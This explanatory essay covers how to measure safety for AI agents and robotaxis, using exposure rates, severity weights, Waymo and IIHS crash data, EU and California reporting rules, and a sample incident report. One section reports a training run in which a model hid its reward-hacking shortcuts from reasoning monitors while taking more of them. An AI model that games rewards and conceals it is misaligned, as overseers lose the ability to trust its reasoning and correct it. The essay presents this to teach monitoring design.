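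Attackers seem to be becoming more active. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attacks that only use AI as a tool are misuse, rather than attacks on an agent. But a company can't assume that the threat to its agents is shrinking just because fewer attacks succeed. To judge that, it would need to count attempts per task, including blocked ones, and allow for those its detectors missed.

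## Which measure should a safety decision rest on?

The right measure depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether its agent is getting safer needs a rate, because counts rise and fall with use. A health ministry that wants to know how much harm the public suffers needs counts at each level of severity, because a system can become safer per task and still hurt more people as its use grows. A share shows where the remaining harm comes from, but to decide where to spend money, a company also needs to know how much harm each remedy would prevent and what it would cost.

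| Decision | Measure to use | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system getting safer? | Harm per unit of exposure | Taking a higher share for a higher error rate |
| How much harm does the public suffer? | Counts at each level of severity | Assuming that a lower rate means less harm |
| Which causes should investigators look at first? | Shares of the remaining harm | Forgetting causes that a defence is holding down |
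| What should we pay for next? | Harm prevented per dollar | Dividing the budget in proportion to shares |

### Adding up different harms

Severity weights involve a value judgement. Suppose an agent makes 50 wrong refunds in a year and attackers take over five accounts. If one takeover is as bad as five wrong refunds, the agent's errors do twice as much harm as the attacks. If it is as bad as 20, the attacks do twice as much harm as the errors.

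MIT's incident tracker scores the severity of each incident across ten categories of harm, which helps users find the worst cases. A single weighted total would hide the judgement behind the weights. Publishing the number of harms at each severity level is safer because readers can apply their own weights.

It also helps to choose outcomes that are easy to define. The Office of Technology Assessment compared deaths where it could, because "wounded" was ambiguous. But even deaths may not all count equally. The Office thought a death from friendly fire damaged morale far more than a similar loss to the enemy, and could make soldiers too cautious afterwards.

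### Why the largest share isn't always the best place to spend

The share of harm caused by attacks leaves out the harm that safeguards prevent. With safeguards, the browser agent in the earlier example suffered five hijacks and made 50 serious errors a year, so attacks caused 9 per cent of the harm. If a manager removed the safeguards because 9 per cent seemed small, hijacks would rise to 315 a year.

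The cost of each remedy also matters. Suppose $20,000 of extra security work would stop four of the five remaining hijacks, and $200,000 of testing would stop 20 of the 50 errors. The security work costs $5,000 per harm prevented, and the testing costs $10,000. If the harms are equally severe, the company should pay for the security work first, even though errors cause ten times as much harm.

The Office of Technology Assessment similarly advised Congress that moving money from weapons to preventing friendly fire would not necessarily save lives. Friendly fire had caused a large share of American deaths in the Gulf War, but superior weapons also keep casualties down.

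The Office also pointed out that some remedies have other uses. Better navigation and radios help an army fight, while an identification device does little beyond reducing friendly fire. The Office recommended comparing only the part of each system's cost that went towards preventing friendly fire.

### Two remedies that each prevent 75 per cent

Estimates of what different remedies would prevent can overlap. The Office of Technology Assessment imagined one group claiming that better knowledge of the battlefield would prevent 75 per cent of friendly fire, and another claiming the same for better identification devices. Both claims could be true, even though they add up to 150 per cent, because either remedy could prevent some of the same incidents.

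This is possible because most incidents result from a series of errors, and preventing any one of them prevents the accident. Suppose a crew takes a wrong turn, fails to report its position and drives in front of another unit, whose gunner mistakes it for the enemy. A compass, a better radio or a better gunsight could each have saved the crew. The Office cites a computer simulation of land combat in which either perfect tactical knowledge or perfect identification eliminated friendly fire.

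Charts that give each incident a single cause hide the overlap between causes. The Office reprinted an Army chart of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributes 45 per cent to poor coordination, 26 per cent to misidentification, 19 per cent to inexperience and 10 per cent to unknown factors. Better identification could prevent more than 26 per cent of such incidents, because a gunner who recognises a friendly tank will hold fire even if poor coordination put it in his sights.

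The overlap also affects how much a second remedy helps. Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes data 40 times a year. An approval step alone would stop 30 of those deletions, and keeping test data separate from live data would also stop 30. Together they would stop between 30 and 40. If each remedy independently missed a quarter of the cases, they would stop about 37 or 38.

Once the company has bought one remedy, the other can prevent at most ten more deletions, so each deletion it prevents costs at least three times as much as it seemed to when the remedy was considered alone. Engineers can estimate the overlap by reviewing past incidents and recording every remedy that would have stopped each one.

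### Exposure measures for AI agents

A rate also needs a suitable denominator. For an AI agent, this could be the number of users, conversations, tasks or tool actions (steps such as opening a file or sending a payment), or the hours the agent works unattended. The choice of denominator can change how two systems rank.

Suppose a company replaces its office agent with a newer version that handles longer tasks. The old version made 20 harmful errors in its last month, and the new version made 24 in its first.

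| Exposure measure | Old version | New version | Old error rate | New error rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10 per 1,000 | 8 per 1,000 | New |
| Conversations | 40,000 | 30,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 | 0.8 per 1,000 | Old |
| Tasks | 50,000 | 40,000 | 0.4 per 1,000 | 0.6 per 1,000 | Old |
| Tool actions | 500,000 | 2 million | 40 per million | 12 per million | New |
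| Hours unattended | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 | New |

The new version looks 50 per cent worse per task but 70 per cent better per action, because it takes 50 actions per task instead of 10.

Errors per task help an employee decide whether to hand over a job, but only if the jobs are similar. If one of the new version's tasks covers as much work as three of the old version's, the old version would make 1.2 errors per 1,000 of these larger jobs and the new version would make 0.6. The company could compare the two versions directly by running both on the same set of jobs.

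The rate of errors per action is easy to lower without making an agent safer. An agent that reads every file twice takes many more actions, most of them harmless, so its error rate drops. A better denominator would include only actions that can do damage, such as deleting, paying or sending. If the old and new versions each took 100,000 of these actions, the new version's 24 errors would give it a higher rate than the old version's 20.

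Errors per user depend on how much each person uses the agent, so a company can lower the figure by signing up people who rarely use it. Errors per unattended hour are most useful for planning supervision, since they show how many errors to expect in a night when nobody is watching.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis have better exposure data than most AI systems because one company, Waymo, publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

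| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's figures by crash type also show rear-end crashes making up a larger share of injury crashes, even though there were fewer of them. Human drivers would have been in about 169 rear-end injury crashes, 17 per cent of their expected total. Waymo's cars were in 88, 48 per cent of theirs. The share nearly tripled because other crashes fell much further. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, for example, fell from an expected 404 to 15.

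These rear-end crashes are now the obvious ones to investigate. They may not be the easiest to prevent, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and has limited control over drivers who hit its cars from behind.

#### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also corrects the injury figure for unreported crashes, which NHTSA puts at 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74 per cent lower instead of 82.

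The rates being compared must also use the same unit. According to Waymo, American police reports for 2022 covered about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's rate normally counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles is below that rate, but it would look worse than human drivers if an analyst compared it with 1.9.

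Waymo compares its robotaxis with all drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. This is a sensible way to estimate how robotaxis change road safety today, but it can't show whether they are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

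#### An independent check

Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside analysis is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 relevant crashes involving self-driving vehicles met that standard.

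Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where data were limited. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84 per cent fewer in Austin. These results don't contradict those from IIHS, because Waymo's figures cover a longer period and a more serious type of crash. However, a single percentage for "robotaxi safety" would hide a lot of variation.

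#### Small numbers and large totals

Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because its cars had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so a fleet that was no safer would almost certainly have had at least one. The evidence from Atlanta is much weaker. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's estimate that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes there. At that rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

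Waymo also uses its crash rates to estimate that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent about 13 injury crashes weekly. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles themselves. If robotaxis led people to travel more, the benefit would be smaller, but robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before they caused more injury crashes than they prevented.

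The estimated number of crashes avoided can also grow even if the cars don't improve. An earlier edition of Waymo's page reported 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and the June 2026 figure was 841. The reduction was 82 per cent in both, so the total grew mainly because the cars had driven further.

The human benchmark changes too. An older edition of Waymo's figures put it at 3.97 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77. If a company publishes only a percentage reduction, readers can't tell whether a change in that percentage comes from the company's own crash rate or from the benchmark.

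### When the measure improves and the problem doesn't

Waymo can't easily hide a crash that injures someone, but many errors by AI models are found only if someone looks for them. So a change that makes errors harder to find can look like an improvement.

This happened at Google in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The shortcuts in the table are cases of reward hacking.

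| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An analyst who searched the reasoning for words about shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, even though inspecting the solutions would have shown that the problem was getting worse.

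If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 per cent drop was therefore a change in what the model wrote.

In a similar run with the reasoning hidden, Google found that the model wrote about shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run, although that run was small and not part of any production model.

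People can respond to pressure in the same way. If a company pays bonuses for fewer recorded incidents, employees may leave incidents unrecorded instead of preventing them. One safeguard is to keep at least one measure, such as a random audit of finished work, separate from both training and bonuses.

### What reporting rules ask for

Governments could require companies to report exposure, but the main rules on AI incidents don't. The federal crash-reporting order leaves out mileage, and according to IIHS, only Waymo provides its driverless miles voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without their mileage.

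The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and the most disruptive events. The reporting duty doesn't require a figure for how much people used the system. Providers must separately monitor how their systems perform in use, which could produce such a figure, but the Act doesn't specify one.

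California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it briefly. From 2027 the Office will summarize these reports annually, but without exposure data it can give only counts, not rates.

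An urgent report can reasonably leave out exposure. An authority that learns of a death needs to know what happened and whether it could happen again, and it can act on one case. IIHS notes that the federal crash order was intended mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. But regulators who also want to know whether AI systems are becoming safer will need a second, routine report on how much people use them, like the mileage reports that California requires for self-driving tests.

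### A model report

The table shows what the online shop with the refund agent could publish for its third year, when the agent handled two million tasks. All the figures are invented.

| Cause | Count | Exposure | Rate per million tasks (95% interval) | Severity | How the shop finds cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 12 | 2 million tasks, 4,000 known attempts | 6 (3.1–10.5) | $60,000 lost, including $20,000 from one account | Security logs and customer complaints |
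| Agent and staff errors | 30 | 2 million tasks | 15 (10–21) | $4,500 lost, at most $900 in one case | Customer complaints |
| Wrongful blocks by the fraud filter | 400 | 2 million tasks screened | 200 (181–221) | $15,500 lost, 20 customers locked out for over a week | Successful appeals |
| Misuse against outsiders | 5 | 2 million tasks | 2.5 (0.8–5.8) | Unknown | Reports from victims and police |

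Self-inflicted failures, which include the wrongful blocks, account for 430 of the 447 incidents (96 per cent) but only 25 per cent of the known financial losses. A board shown only one of these figures would have a very different idea of the shop's main problem depending on which one it saw.

The error rate fell from 20 per million tasks in the second year to 15 in the third. With so few errors, the true rate could have fallen by more than half or risen by about 40 per cent. This range assumes that incidents are independent, so the shop should also report how many separate faults caused the 30 errors.

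The last column matters because customers don't report every error. Suppose the shop also checked 40,000 randomly chosen tasks and found six errors. That is 150 per million, ten times the recorded rate, with an interval from 55 to 327. The agent and staff probably made about 300 errors that year, and customers reported 30 of them. If the shop repeats the audit next year, it can tell whether errors have become rarer or customers have just complained less.

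The audit could also change what the shop buys. An extra identity check would cost $20,000 and prevent $45,000 of losses from attacks. It would also wrongly block another 100 customers, at a cost of about $3,900, so each dollar spent would save about $2.05. A check on refunds would cost $10,000 and prevent two-thirds of the losses from errors. Counting only recorded losses, it would save $3,000, or 30 cents per dollar spent.

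If unreported errors cost as much on average as recorded ones, the refund check would save $30,000, or $3 for each dollar spent, and would be the better purchase. The audit of 40,000 tasks found too few errors to show whether they do. The shop should therefore audit more tasks and record the cost of each error before it decides, especially since customers are unlikely to report refunds that are too large.
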